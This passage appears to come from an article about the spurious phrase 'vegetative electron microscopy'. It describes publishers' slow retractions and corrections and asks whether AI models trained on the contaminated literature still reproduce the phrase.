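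Publishers were slow to act even after volunteers had exposed the microscopy phrase. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, and MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another paper. Elsevier at first defended it as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. By April 2025, Elsevier had issued a correction, but Google Scholar still listed 22 papers with the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues feared that it might now be a permanent part of AI models. That may be too pessimistic, because newer training text also includes articles that debunk the phrase, and models seem to handle falsehoods better when they have learned from fact-checks. The models in the 2025 test are now old, so we can't tell from it whether today's models still produce the phrase.
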